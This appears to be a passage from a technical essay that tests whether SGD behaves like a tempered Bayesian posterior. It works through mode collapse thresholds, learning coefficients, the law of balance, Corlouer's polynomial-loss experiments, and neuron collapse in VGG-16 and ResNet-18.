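| 5 to 4 | 47 to 45.5 | 2 to 1 | 0.048 |
| 1 to 0 | 40 to 37.5 | 2 to 1 | 0.065 |

The first dead mode doesn't lower λ, just as in the two-weight network. Later ones lower it more, because the weights freed by each dead mode can vary more widely when other modes are dead too. Going from rank 5 to rank 4 lowers λ by 1.5. Without the multiplicity term, the threshold for that step would be about 0.053 instead of 0.048.

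In Chen and colleagues' teacher-student model, by comparison, SGD removes every mode weaker than ηζ²/2, which is 0.2 when the learning rate η is 0.4 and the label noise variance ζ² is 1. At n = 10,000, a mode just below 0.2 improves the fit by nearly 200 nats, while removing it from a rank-5 network reduces complexity by fewer than 12 nats. At n = 1,000,000, the ordinary posterior would keep any fifth mode stronger than about 0.006, but SGD's threshold would still be 0.2.

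The thresholds in the table are probably too high, because the free energy formula assumes a fixed true distribution and a large n. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, note that λ and m can jump when the true distribution changes only slightly. For example, when they fit a mixture of two normal distributions with known variances, λ is 3/2 if the data come from two distinct components, however close together, and 3/4 if they come from one. With real data, the posterior cannot change so abruptly over such a small difference.

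A weak fifth mode in the linear network raises the same issue. When the loss tolerance is larger than about s², a mode of strength s is indistinguishable from a dead one, and the volume of low-loss parameters shrinks with the exponent for rank 4. The exponent for rank 5 applies only at smaller tolerances, and n samples resolve tolerances down to about 1/n. The complexity advantage of dropping the mode is therefore closer to 1.5 log(ns²) than to 1.5 log n. At s = 0.053, it is about 5 nats instead of 14, so the posterior would keep the mode. The threshold for keeping the mode falls to about 0.02, which increases the disagreement with SGD.

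### Matching the temperature to SGD

A defender of the tempered view can choose a temperature at which the posterior drops the same modes as SGD. Using only the fit and λ terms, an effective sample size N makes the threshold for going from rank 5 to rank 4 equal to 0.2 when

0.02N = 1.5 log N,

which gives N ≈ 460. With 10,000 samples, that is a temperature of about 22. (The correction for weak modes lowers N to about 110.) This is in the range that the Langevin formula gives for ordinary learning rates and batch sizes, so the temperature is not implausible in itself.

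SGD's threshold stays at 0.2 as the data set grows. The tempered threshold does too, because the Langevin temperature rises in proportion to n. We therefore need to check whether a temperature chosen to fit one observation also fits others.

One such observation would be how the threshold changes with the learning rate η. SGD's threshold is proportional to η. In the Langevin formula, the effective sample size is proportional to 1/η, so the tempered threshold scales as the square root of η log(1/η). The next table sets the two thresholds equal at η = 0.4 and shows how they change as η decreases, with label noise and batch size fixed.

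| Learning rate η | SGD drops modes weaker than | Effective sample size | Tempered posterior drops modes weaker than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 460 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1,840 | 0.11 |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 4,600 | 0.074 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 18,400 | 0.040 |

Lowering η from 0.4 to 0.04 lowers SGD's threshold by a factor of 10 but the tempered threshold by a factor of only 2.7. A fifth mode of strength 0.03 would therefore survive SGD at η = 0.04 but not the tempered posterior. If we include the correction for weak modes, the logarithm disappears, but the tempered threshold still grows as √η rather than in proportion to η. The thresholds also scale differently in the two-weight network. For a small slope k, the neuron dies under SGD when T exceeds about k. In a tempered posterior with effective sample size proportional to 1/T, the slope becomes hard to distinguish from zero once T is of order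 k².

The temperature would have to grow roughly as η² to reproduce SGD's threshold at every learning rate. The Langevin formula does not give this scaling when the label noise is fixed. Hennick and De Baerdemacker's temperature also depends on how freely SGD can move, so it might scale this way, but they do not derive such a dependence on η.

Under the assumptions of Chen and colleagues, every mode evolves independently, so SGD's threshold is 0.2 however many modes are alive. The free energy threshold depends on the rank. At an effective sample size of 460, it is about 0.09 for going from rank 10 to rank 9 and about 0.24 for going from rank 1 to rank 0. Training a network with several modes of strength around 0.15 could therefore distinguish between the two accounts at a single learning rate.

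### Fluctuations of the surviving modes

The modes that survive provide another estimate of the temperature. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies how SGD learns each mode of a deep linear network, using the continuous-time equation with parameter-dependent noise and assuming that the layers are balanced and aligned with the teacher's modes. Without label noise, a learned mode settles exactly at the teacher's value, because the gradient noise vanishes there. With label noise, it keeps fluctuating, and for small η its distribution is approximately Gaussian. In the paper's experiments, the strongest mode had a strength of 1. SGD concentrated sharply at that value without label noise, and adding label noise with a variance of 0.1 produced a visible, roughly Gaussian spread.

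This is favorable to the tempered view, since a tempered posterior around a well-supported mode is also approximately Gaussian. Corlouer and colleagues themselves describe SGD with label noise as approximating a Boltzmann distribution at finite times. But their formula for the variance does not correspond to one temperature. In a network with L layers, a mode of strength s has a variance of about

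(L/2) T σ² s^(2(L−1)/L),

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. With two layers, this is Tσ²s, so a mode of strength 4 has four times the variance of a mode of strength 1. In a tempered posterior, both would have a variance of about 1/(βn), because the loss is equally curved as a function of either strength.

The size of the fluctuations is an even greater problem for the temperature chosen earlier to explain which modes die. When ηζ² = 0.4, a mode with a data strength of 1 has an average strength of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.57 under the stationary density of the teacher-student model. A posterior with an effective sample size of 460 has a standard deviation of only 0.05, about a twelfth as large. Matching SGD's fluctuations would require an effective sample size of about 3, at which the data could barely distinguish a mode of strength 1, which SGD keeps, from no mode at all.

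The reason is that gradient noise in this model grows with the strength of the mode, so weak modes receive little of it, while a Langevin equation with constant noise perturbs all the weights equally. Corlouer and colleagues also compared SGD with simulations of both kinds of noise in a network trained without label noise. With parameter-dependent noise, the distribution at the end of training was narrower than with constant noise and closer to SGD's. It was still wider than SGD's, which they attribute to the simulation's finite time steps.

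They suspect that even with label noise, the Boltzmann form is temporary and SGD eventually converges to a single point. Their stationary formula does not settle this because it holds only where noise along the mode is positive, which excludes the point where the mode is dead. In the teacher-student model, modes below the collapse threshold do converge to a point mass at zero.

### Probability on a single point

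Collapsed SGD puts all its probability on u = w = 0, and no temperature, even an infinite one, gives a tempered posterior such a point mass. If the prior φ is smooth and the loss is finite, the posterior density, which is proportional to φ(θ)e^(−βnL(θ)), is bounded near any given point. A ball of radius r around the point therefore has probability at most a constant times its volume, which goes to zero with r, so the point itself has probability zero.

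The condition on the prior is necessary because a prior that gives the dead point positive probability can produce a posterior that does too. Some statisticians use such priors to select variables. But the tempered-sampler view relies on the shape of the loss and a smooth prior, so adding a point mass to the prior would assume what the view is supposed to explain.

Ziyin and colleagues (2025) draw a similar conclusion for noise levels below the collapse threshold. By the law of balance, SGD ends on the lines u = w and u = −w. A line has no area, so a posterior with a smooth prior gives it probability zero, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between SGD's distribution and the posterior is infinite in both directions. When they simulated gradient descent with constant Gaussian noise on the same loss, it kept drifting along the valley of minima instead of settling on those lines. They conclude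 that symmetries make SGD unsuitable for approximating a Bayesian posterior.

An infinite divergence is a very strict criterion, though. Predictions depend only on v = uw, and the divergence would be infinite even if SGD and the posterior gave v the same distribution. A real run also doesn't reach the dead point exactly in finite time. With η = 0.2 and a batch size of one, the weights in the two-weight network typically shrink by about 4% per step, so after 1,000 steps they are around 10⁻¹⁷ times their initial size. A posterior also gives positive probability to a neighborhood of that size. As in the double well, a little noise that does not vanish at the dead point would remove SGD's point mass.

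So a fair comparison has to count weights close to zero as well as those exactly at zero. In the two-weight network, the tempered posterior at an effective sample size of 100 puts v within 0.01 of zero with a probability of about 10%. The probability falls to 1.5% for a distance of 0.001 and 0.2% for 0.0001. Above its critical noise level, SGD eventually brings v within all of these distances with a probability close to one.

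The weights differ even more than the outputs. When v is close to zero in the posterior, usually only one of the two weights is small. About 83% of the posterior probability with v within 0.01 of zero has at least one of u and w larger than 0.1 in absolute value. In their single-neuron simulation, Chen and colleagues counted a neuron as collapsed only if the pair of weights was within 0.01 of the origin. By that criterion, the tempered posterior for the two-weight network gives the dead state a probability of at most about 0.014% at any temperature.

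This difference matters in practice when the learning rate falls. If η becomes so small that noise no longer matters, a neuron with u = 1 and w = 0 recovers most of its useful strength within about 1/η steps. It has no effect on the output at first, but w immediately receives a gradient. A neuron that has spent 1,000 steps collapsing under the higher learning rate has to regrow both weights from around 10⁻¹⁷, which takes about 200/η steps.

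## Whether SGD follows the learning coefficient or vanishing noise when losses are equal

A dead neuron usually raises the loss, so whether a tempered posterior prefers it depends on the temperature. When two regions have the same loss, the fit terms cancel. Apart from the multiplicity term and constants, their free energies then differ by

(λ₁ − λ₂) log(βn).

When losses are equal, a higher temperature weakens the preference for the lower learning coefficient λ but cannot reverse it while βn is well above one. Equal-loss cases are therefore a cleaner test, because a defender of the tempered view cannot choose a temperature to fit the result. On the vanishing-noise view, where SGD goes depends on where the gradient noise remains nonzero, regardless of λ.

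### Four polynomial losses

Corlouer (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, ran such tests on models with one or two parameters. The model's output is Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial in the parameters, and the labels are pure noise. Both x and the label ε are independent standard normal variables, so the best value of Q is zero. With squared errors halved, the average loss is ½Q² plus a constant, and every point where Q = 0 is a global minimum. The gradient on a batch is

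(Q · A − C) ∇Q,

where A is the batch average of x² and C is the batch average of εx. On the set where Q = 0, the first term vanishes and only −C∇Q remains. Since C varies from batch to batch, noise survives at a minimum unless ∇Q is also zero there.

At these minima, the noise covariance of a single sample is ∇Q∇Qᵀ, which is also the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Corlouer derives that the two matrices are proportional and concludes that SGD has no noise in directions where the loss is flat to second order.

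Corlouer calculates λ with a shortcut that gives twice the exact value for a product of powers. The shortcut does not apply at the origin of the two-dimensional losses, which are not simple products there. The table gives the exact values, with m = 1 unless stated.

| Loss Q² | Minimum where SGD starts | λ there | λ at the competing minimum | Noise at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
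| (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴ | −w₀ | 1/2 | 1/4 at w₀ | yes | moves to w₀ |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | line w₁ = 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 at the origin | yes | drifts toward the origin |
| (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴ | −w₀ | 1/4 | 1/6 at w₀ | no | stays |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | line w₁ = 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 at the origin, with m = 2 | no | stays |

SGD moved in the two cases where noise remained at the starting minimum and stayed there in the two where noise vanished. The competing minimum had a lower λ in three of the four cases, but SGD moved toward it in only two.

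### Leaving a sharp minimum

For the first loss, Corlouer set w₀ = 1.8, η = 0.01 and B = 20, and started 10,000 runs at random points between the two minima. The number of runs near −w₀ fell exponentially, and within 500 steps almost all of them had moved to w₀. With 10,000 samples and a flat prior, the posterior also favors w₀, by about 59 to 1.

However, the agreement depends on the learning rate. Corlouer found that runs escaped only when η was above about 0.007 and w₀ was above about 1.6. At w₀ = 1.5, λ at each minimum is unchanged and the posterior still favors w₀ by about 45 to 1, but SGD does not escape.

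The learning rate times the curvature at −w₀ is a better predictor. For the halved squared error, that curvature is 16w₀⁴. With the other setting kept at its value in the main experiment, each of Corlouer's thresholds corresponds to a product a little over 1. The post's gradient formula is twice the derivative of its stated loss, and with that formula the thresholds correspond to products of 2.1 to 2.4. Even without noise, gradient descent becomes unstable when the product exceeds 2. Under either formula, SGD leaves −w₀ because its steps are too large for such a sharp minimum.

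Step size also matters for crossing the barrier between the minima. At the top of the barrier, w = −w₀/3, the derivative of Q is zero, so every sample's gradient is zero too. The top is therefore an invariant point, which a continuous path cannot cross. SGD crosses it only because a discrete step can jump over it. Corlouer noticed that increasing w₀ makes escape easier even though it raises the barrier, because it also makes the minimum sharper.

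### Drifting along a line of minima

The first two-dimensional loss, where Q = (w₁² + w₂²)w₁, is a better test of the preference for low λ because its minima form the line w₁ = 0, so no barrier separates the origin from the other minima. Corlouer started 1,000 runs at random points on this line. After 5,000 steps, their distribution had shifted toward the origin but had not reached it.

On the line, ∇Q points in the w₁ direction and has length w₂², so batch noise pushes SGD off the line. Once w₁ is nonzero, the average gradient reduces |w₂| and pulls w₁ back to zero. SGD zigzags across the line and comes a little closer to the origin each time.

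We can calculate the speed from the continuous-time equation. For a given w₂, the loss pulls w₁ back at the rate w₂⁴, and the noise adds variance at the rate Tw₂⁴, so w₁ settles to a variance of T/2. The average gradient on w₂ is about 2w₂³w₁², which gives

dw₂/dt ≈ −Tw₂³.

With η = 0.01 and B = 20, halving w₂ from 1 to 0.5 takes about 300,000 steps, and each further halving takes four times as long as the one before. This agrees with Corlouer's observation that runs slow down greatly near the most degenerate point. Corlouer conjectures that SGD and the posterior both end up entirely at the origin as time goes to infinity.

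Constant isotropic noise would also move SGD toward the origin. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the fluctuations in w₁ widen as w₂ shrinks, and the drift is approximately −Tσ²/w₂. This is the widening-channel effect in Larsson's theorem, and it gets stronger toward the origin, whereas the drift from real batch noise gets weaker.

### A tie in λ

Corlouer's most striking result is for the loss (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴, where Q = (w₁² + w₂²)w₁² and the gradient of Q is zero on the whole line w₁ = 0. Corlouer again used η = 0.01 and B = 20. The distribution of 1,000 runs along the line was still broad after 5,000 steps, and runs with momentum that began away from the line approached it and then stopped. The runs that began off the line are more informative, because a run that starts exactly on it cannot move.

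Corlouer presents this as a case where SGD fails to reach a more degenerate minimum. To check how much more degenerate the origin is, we can use polar coordinates, with w₁ = r cos φ. The loss becomes r⁸cos⁴φ, which is below ε when r² is less than ε^(1/4)/|cos φ|. The area of the low-loss region around the origin is therefore about

½ ε^(1/4) ∫ dφ/|cos φ|.

The integral diverges in the direction of the line, where cos φ = 0. Limiting r to a small disc cuts off the divergence and leaves a factor of log(1/ε). So the area is of order ε^(1/4) log(1/ε), which means λ = 1/4 and m = 2. Elsewhere on the line, the loss is approximately w₂⁴w₁⁴ with w₂ nearly constant, so λ is again 1/4, but m = 1.

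The line and the origin therefore have the same λ, and only the multiplicity term makes the posterior favor the origin. This effect grows extremely slowly with sample size. Suppose the prior is flat and w₂ is restricted to the range from −1 to 1. The region with |w₂| below 0.1, a tenth of the range, then has about 15% of the posterior probability at 10,000 samples and 21% at a million. Reaching 50% would take about 2 × 10¹³ samples. A broad distribution along the line is therefore close to the posterior at any realistic sample size.

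A small change to the model removes the tie. Let Q be (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁², so that the loss is the square of this expression. In polar coordinates, the loss is r¹²cos⁴φ, and the low-loss area around the origin is about

½ ε^(1/6) ∫ |cos φ|^(−2/3) dφ.

This integral is finite, so λ = 1/6 and m = 1. On the rest of the line, the loss is approximately w₂⁸w₁⁴, and λ is still 1/4. The gradient of Q is again zero along the whole line, so SGD cannot move along it. With constant isotropic noise, w₂ would drift toward the origin at about −Tσ²/w₂, as in the zigzag example. But Hitchcock and Hoogland raise doubts about global convergence, so this local drift may not lead to the full posterior.

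In this modified example, SGD does conflict with the preference for low λ, but mainly in principle. The gap in λ is only 1/12, and the posterior probability that |w₂| is below 0.1 is still about 20% at a million samples and reaches half at about 10¹². The two posteriors become clearly different only with far more data than anyone could collect.

The one-dimensional loss (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴ has the same gap in λ. Corlouer never saw a run leave the less degenerate minimum, with or without momentum. The barrier is at −w₀/5, so 40% of runs that start at random between the minima begin on the less degenerate side. With small steps, they stay there. For w₀ = 1, the posterior puts about 21% of its weight on that side at 10,000 samples and 16% at a million. The disagreement is clear but moderate at these sample sizes. SGD's share does not change with n, so the ratio of its share to the posterior's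 grows without limit as n increases.

### Drawn in or stuck

The word "sticky" covers two different effects. Noise can draw SGD toward a set, as in the stochastic attractivity that Chen and colleagues prove. SGD can also stop moving along a set because the gradient and the noise both vanish there. Both effects occur in Corlouer's fourth loss, but in different directions.

Close to the line, apart from the effect of the average gradient, each step multiplies w₁ by about 1 + 2ηw₂²C. Since C averages zero, this multiplicative noise draws SGD toward the line, as in the double well. With Corlouer's settings and w₂ = 1, the noise lowers the typical distance from the line by only about 5% over 5,000 steps. The average gradient reduces w₁ to about 0.07 or less in the same time, so ordinary descent rather than noise brings the runs to the line.

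The movement in w₂ is proportional to w₁², so it shrinks to zero faster than w₁. If a run follows the average gradient from w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 1 to the line, w₂ changes by only about 0.005. Nothing draws the run to the particular point where it ends, and a run that started at a different w₂ would end at a different point.

Attraction can bring SGD to the same place from any starting point, as in the double well, where all runs above the collapse threshold end at the local maximum. With sticking, the final distribution depends on the initialization. Sticking on a line of minima is therefore evidence against treating SGD as a posterior sampler, but not evidence that SGD favors that line over other minima.

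SGD can also stop making progress while noise is still present. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) describes regions where differences in loss are too small to distinguish from the gradient noise. These regions "appear singular" to the optimizer even if the exact loss is not flat. But SGD can keep moving within them, which it cannot do on Corlouer's line.

### Balance along a valley

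Noise that does not vanish can also make SGD strongly favor some points over others where λ and m are constant. In the two-weight network, the loss, λ and m are the same at every point of the valley uw = k, where k is the nonzero best slope. SGD still drives the weights to |u| = |w| because of the law of balance.

A direct calculation shows why, without the continuous-time equation. The gradient on u is proportional to w, and the gradient on w is proportional to u, with the same factor. One step therefore changes u to u + sw and w to w + su, where s is minus the learning rate times the batch derivative of the loss with respect to uw. Squaring and subtracting gives

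(u + sw)² − (w + su)² = (1 − s²)(u² − w²).

Each small step with nonzero s shrinks the imbalance, whatever the sign of s. Gradient descent on the average loss has s = 0 once it reaches the valley, so it stops at whatever imbalance remains. In SGD with noisy labels, s keeps fluctuating and the imbalance goes to zero. For y = 0.1x + ε, with η = 0.1 and a batch size of 10, the imbalance falls by a factor of e about every 250 steps. If the model fitted every sample perfectly, s would be zero throughout the valley, and SGD would also stop where it reached the valley.

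In their 2025 paper, Ziyin and colleagues prove a general version for any two groups of weights u and w that the network can rescale in opposite directions without changing its output. In a ReLU network, the incoming and outgoing weights of each neuron have this property. The law is

d/dt (‖u‖² − ‖w‖²) = −T(uᵀC₁u − wᵀC₂w),

where C₁ and C₂ describe how much the relevant derivatives vary between samples. The right-hand side is zero when the gradient noise on u and on w has the same total variance. With single weights this means |u| = |w|, but with vectors the norms can differ. Ziyin and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 20 inputs, 200 hidden neurons and 20 outputs. The norms of the two layers became approximately equal, while the two noise terms balanced exactly.

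The posterior, however, does not favor any part of the valley. If we describe a point by v = uw and log(u/w), a flat prior on the weights is also flat in log(u/w). The loss depends only on v, so the posterior is uniform in log(u/w) along the valley at every temperature. Equal stretches of log(u/w) therefore have the same free energy, including the constants that the asymptotic formula omits. In *Understanding and inverse design of implicit bias in stochastic learning*, Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) likewise find that the stationary density for isotropic noise cannot be normalized, because each valley has infinite volume. They continue the calculation by keeping only the balanced point from each valley.

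The experiments used SGD itself. In a ReLU network, the ratios between each neuron's outgoing and incoming norms started between 0 and 4, and all of them converged to about 1 long before training ended. The query and key matrices of an attention layer, which determine how strongly it connects different inputs, balanced in the same way, as did the two factors in a matrix completion task. These results agree with the law of balance.

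A prior that favors small weights would make the posterior prefer balance somewhat. With a standard normal prior on both weights and k = 0.1, the posterior density in log(u/w) peaks at u = w, but at a ratio of 20 to 1 it is still about 40% of its peak, so the preference is weak. SGD converges to exact balance at any positive noise level, and a lower T only slows convergence.

One could still describe the outcome as a preference for flat minima, because the curvature across the valley is proportional to u² + w², which is smallest at |u| = |w|. But λ is the same all along the valley, so a preference for low curvature is not necessarily a preference for low λ.

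### A missing mechanism

The 2023 LessWrong post *My impression of singular learning theory* assumes that SGD has a stationary distribution exponential in the loss, as it would with constant isotropic noise. One commenter doubted that singular learning theory would apply to real networks, because they could see why SGD would find broad basins but not why it would be drawn to the special points where several basins intersect. Another commenter suggested a test case with output θ₁θ₂x and loss θ₁²θ₂², where the theory favors the origin over the rest of the two axes.

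The skeptical commenter is right about that exact loss. There is one sample with a fixed label, so SGD has no gradient noise. With small steps, θ₁² − θ₂² stays nearly constant, and a run that starts at (1, 0.5) stops at about (0.87, 0) instead of continuing to the origin.

Noisy labels can drive SGD to the singular point, even though only m distinguishes that point from the rest of the axes. If x is standard normal and y is pure noise with unit variance, the derivative of the loss with respect to θ₁θ₂ keeps fluctuating on the axes, so the imbalance shrinks as it does in the valley uw = k. The critical noise level is zero because the data do not support a nonzero slope, so both weights go to zero at any noise level. With squared error, η = 0.1 and a batch size of 10, the larger weight halves about every 350 steps.

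Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion (2024), in *SGD vs GD*, find a similar contrast in two-layer linear networks. In continuous time, gradient descent preserves the rank of the initial weights, whereas SGD with label noise reduces it regardless of the initialization.

This mechanism moves SGD toward a singular point only if noise persists on the set of minima and its average effect points toward that point. The modified version of Corlouer's fourth loss has a more singular point on its line of minima, but SGD never reaches it because the noise vanishes on that line.

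### Sharper minima

The 2021 paper by Ziyin and colleagues contains another example that appears to contradict a preference for simple or flat solutions. The loss on one sample is

½[−(w₁ − w₂)² − (w₁ + w₂)² + (w₁ − w₂)⁴ + (w₁ + w₂)⁴ − 2aw₂² + xbw₁²],

where x is 1 or −1 with equal probability and a and b are positive. The average loss has four minima (for a below 2). Two are at w₁ = ±1/√2 with w₂ = 0, and two are at w₁ = 0 with w₂ = ±√((1 + a)/2). If we measure sharpness by the sum of the second derivatives, the first pair has 8 − 2a and the second pair has 8 + 10a. Ziyin and colleagues prove that for learning rates below some constant and a suitable b, SGD can converge only to the sharper pair, provided that both parameters stay between −1 and 1.

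This does not conflict with free energy. The sharper minima are also deeper, so the posterior favors the same pair as SGD. Substituting the coordinates into the average loss gives −1/4 at the flatter pair and −(1 + a)²/4 at the sharper pair. For a = 0.1, the difference is 0.0525. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood per sample, 1,000 samples favor the sharper pair by about 52 nats, and its higher curvature reduces this advantage by only about 0.14 nats. All four minima are quadratic in both directions, so λ = 1 at each and does not affect the comparison.

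Setting a = 0 makes the example a test of the two views. The average loss is then symmetric between w₁ and w₂, so all four minima have the same loss, second derivatives, λ and m. If the prior also treats both parameters alike, any tempered posterior gives exactly half its weight to the two minima with w₁ = 0 and half to the two with w₂ = 0. Only the gradient noise differs between the pairs. It acts on w₁ with size b|w₁|, so it vanishes at the first pair and persists at the second.

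With b = 10, η = 0.05 and a batch size of one, a step multiplies w₁ by 1.6 or 0.6 with equal probability when both parameters are close to zero. The product of these factors is 0.96, so the typical size of w₁ shrinks. Away from zero, the other terms subtract 0.2w₁² + 0.6w₂² from both factors. For runs that start with both parameters between −0.9 and 0.9, this never increases either factor's absolute value, so w₁ goes to zero with probability one. Unless w₂ is exactly zero, w₂ then settles at 0.71 or −0.71. Every such run therefore ends at one of the two minima where the noise vanishes, even if it starts right next to one of the other two.

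The same argument works for a = −0.1, where the minima with w₁ = 0 are flatter but have a loss 0.0475 higher. With 1,000 samples, the posterior favors the other pair of minima by about 47 nats, and SGD still ends where the noise vanishes.

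## Whether the effect survives outside toy models with a constant learning rate

Almost all the runs described so far share three features that could explain the results. The learning rate is large and constant, the gradient noise vanishes exactly where SGD ends up, and the theory places no limit on training time. If practical training lacks even one of these, SGD might escape the maxima and saddles.

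In their 2021 paper, Ziyin and colleagues call their constructions "minimal and simplistic toy examples that are far from practice" and leave open whether larger networks behave the same way. As indirect evidence that they might, they mention that the loss of large trained networks often still curves downward in some directions, but they acknowledge that SGD may not have left those saddles yet. Chen and colleagues tested large networks, but their theory leaves out the additional invariant sets that ReLU networks may have.

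### What the escape theorems assume

Ziyin and colleagues cite Pemantle (1990) and Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues (2020) for the result that SGD escapes saddles when the learning rate decreases to zero. The 2015 theorem of Ge, Huang and colleagues relies on adding artificial noise to the gradient. Ziyin and colleagues (2024) list all three works as examples of a literature that often assumes some noise remains at the saddle. Results that rely on this assumption cover only Type-I saddles.

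The toy examples of convergence to a maximum or saddle violate both assumptions, that the learning rate decreases and that noise remains. Some also violate other assumptions. The noise in the quadratic example is unbounded, and the saddle of the neuron with the ambiguous label lacks the downward curvature that the theorems require.

The effect does not require these further failures. In the quartic example with a = −0.1, the noise stays bounded and the loss curves downward at the maximum, yet every run still ends at that maximum.

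For the ambiguous-label network, Ziyin and colleagues also checked an assumption from Daneshmand and colleagues (2018) that the batch gradient always has a random component along the direction of most negative curvature. This assumption fails when both weights are zero, which is where SGD ends up. Another common assumption, that there is a limit on how quickly the second derivatives change, fails for this network only when the weights are large, so its failure cannot explain what happens near zero.

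Vanishing noise is the least artificial feature of the examples, and the constant learning rate is easier to question. In real networks, the noise vanishes because of the symmetry of the architecture. Randomly cropping or flipping the training images does not stop the noise from vanishing, since the symmetry holds for the altered images too.

### Lowering the learning rate

In the quadratic example with a = −1, the logarithm of θ's distance from the maximum grows by about η/2 per step when η is small. If the learning rate decreases slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite, the total growth is unbounded, and θ eventually escapes even though the noise vanishes at the maximum.

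"Eventually" can mean a very long time, though. Suppose SGD takes 100 steps at η = 0.8 and then uses a rate of 0.8/k on the k-th step after that. The distance then grows only as about k^0.4, so θ typically takes more than 10³⁰ steps to get back to where it started.

A sudden drop to a moderate rate works much better. At η = 0.2 the two factors are 0.8 and 1.4, so Λ = ½ log 1.12 ≈ +0.057, compared with −0.327 at η = 0.8. Undoing each step at 0.8 therefore takes about 5.8 steps at 0.2. The fastest escape, at η = 0.25, takes 5.6 steps, and after a tenfold drop to 0.08 it takes about 10.

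A learning rate schedule that reaches zero can also leave θ trapped. If η falls linearly from 0.8 to zero, the average of Λ over the whole schedule is about −0.022, so after 1,000 steps θ is typically around 10⁻¹⁰ times its initial size. The escape theorems do not cover this schedule because the sum of the learning rates is finite.

Computer arithmetic sets a further limit. Double-precision numbers cannot represent positive values smaller than about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so a parameter that starts near 1 rounds to exactly zero after roughly 2,300 steps at η = 0.8. In single precision, this happens after only about 320 steps. Once the parameter is exactly zero, changing the learning rate cannot make it nonzero again.

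A little additive noise, meaning noise that does not depend on θ, would prevent this. Suppose it keeps θ about 0.001 from the maximum while the learning rate is high. Once the rate falls to 0.2, θ typically grows to 0.5 within about 110 steps, however long the high-rate phase lasted. In practice, additive noise may therefore matter more for recovery than for trapping.

Ramachandran and Sra trained a network of six GELU neurons with strong label noise, and the neurons merged into clusters at η = 0.2. After 3,000 steps, they lowered the learning rate to 0.01, reduced the label noise and added a rapidly oscillating component to the target function. The merged neurons then separated. Collapse was therefore reversible in this network, but the lower learning rate may not fully explain the separation, because the new target also favored neurons that differ.

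### How much support noise can overcome at ordinary settings

The skeptic's stronger argument concerns the size of the noise. In the two-weight network, a neuron with a small slope k dies when T exceeds about k. With unit label noise, a working neuron's better fit lowers the free energy by about nk²/2 nats. SGD can therefore kill a neuron only if its better fit lowers the free energy by less than about nT²/2 nats.

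With η = 0.1, a batch size of 128 and 50,000 samples, T is about 0.0008 and nT²/2 is only 0.015 nats, so SGD eliminates only neurons that the posterior only slightly favors keeping. The noise also acts slowly. Even a neuron with no support in the data would take about 15,000 steps to shrink tenfold.

Momentum makes each step depend on a running sum of past gradients. The usual momentum of 0.9 multiplies the effective learning rate by ten, which raises T to 0.008 and the support that noise can overcome to 1.5 nats, still a weak preference. The conflict also grows with the size of the data set and in proportion to the variance of the label noise. Without momentum, the support that noise can overcome reaches 10 nats at about 33 million samples.

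So for this small network the conflict mostly disappears at common settings, unless the data set is very large or the labels are very noisy. The calculation does not transfer directly to deep networks, where the gradients have a different scale and many neurons share the same task, so experiments are needed to find out whether collapse happens there.

### VGG-16 and ResNet-18

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. They replaced the usual ReLU activation with GELU because the rescaling symmetry of ReLU neurons might create larger invariant sets that would complicate the measurements.

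The replacement also largely rules out a different kind of neuron death. If the input to a ReLU neuron is negative for every training sample, the neuron outputs zero and receives no gradient, even when its weights are large. *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2025) proves that the gradient of an inactive neuron stays zero throughout training. Weight decay then shrinks its weights exponentially, as *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) shows. *Spec2Weights* (2026) identifies an exception in which weight decay, with a momentum of 0.9, can reverse the signs of the neuron's weights and switch it back on, but only if the learning rate times the decay strength exceeds 0.0026. In the runs of Chen and colleagues at η = 0.1, this product was 0.00005.

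Chen and colleagues counted a neuron as vanishing if its incoming and outgoing weights were below 10% of the largest norm in its layer, and two neurons as identical if the distance between their weights was less than 10% of their norms. The appendix instead applies the threshold of 0.1 to a normalized squared distance, which allows a distance of up to about 32% of the norms. Even that is strict, since two unrelated neurons would have a normalized squared distance of about 2.

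After 100,000 steps at η = 0.1, some layers of VGG-16 contained large clusters of nearly identical neurons. ResNet-18 had similar clusters after a million steps at η = 0.02. When Chen and colleagues sorted the neurons by their incoming weights alone, the outgoing weights fell into the same clusters, as expected near an invariant set. Higher learning rates and more label noise generally left fewer independent neurons. In VGG-16, the fraction of independent neurons dropped sharply between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512.

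Changing the batch size at a fixed learning rate of 0.02 shifted the number of independent neurons in complicated ways. This was unexpected because, if only T = η/B matters, halving the batch size should have the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Chen and colleagues suspect the mismatch arises because, unlike in their theory, training goes through a shuffled data set instead of picking samples independently, and random transformations of the images add further randomness.

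Shuffling would not remove the effect in the quadratic example. Each pass through the two samples multiplies θ by 0.52 in either order, so the distance to the maximum is certain to shrink, at the same average rate as when samples are picked independently.

Weight decay could explain the pattern without any noise. Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005 and a momentum of 0.9 in their image experiments. With these settings and η = 0.1, the weights of a neuron that receives no gradient from the data shrink by about 0.05% per step, reaching a tenth of their original size in about 4,600 steps. The rate of shrinkage is proportional to the learning rate and does not depend on the batch size, so after a fixed number of steps, weight decay alone could leave fewer independent neurons at higher learning rates without a matching effect of batch size.

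The runs with label noise are better evidence that noise matters, because the learning rate and weight decay stayed fixed. But random labels also weaken the average gradient that keeps a neuron alive, so weight decay can shrink the neuron more easily. Repeating the experiments without weight decay would help separate the two causes.

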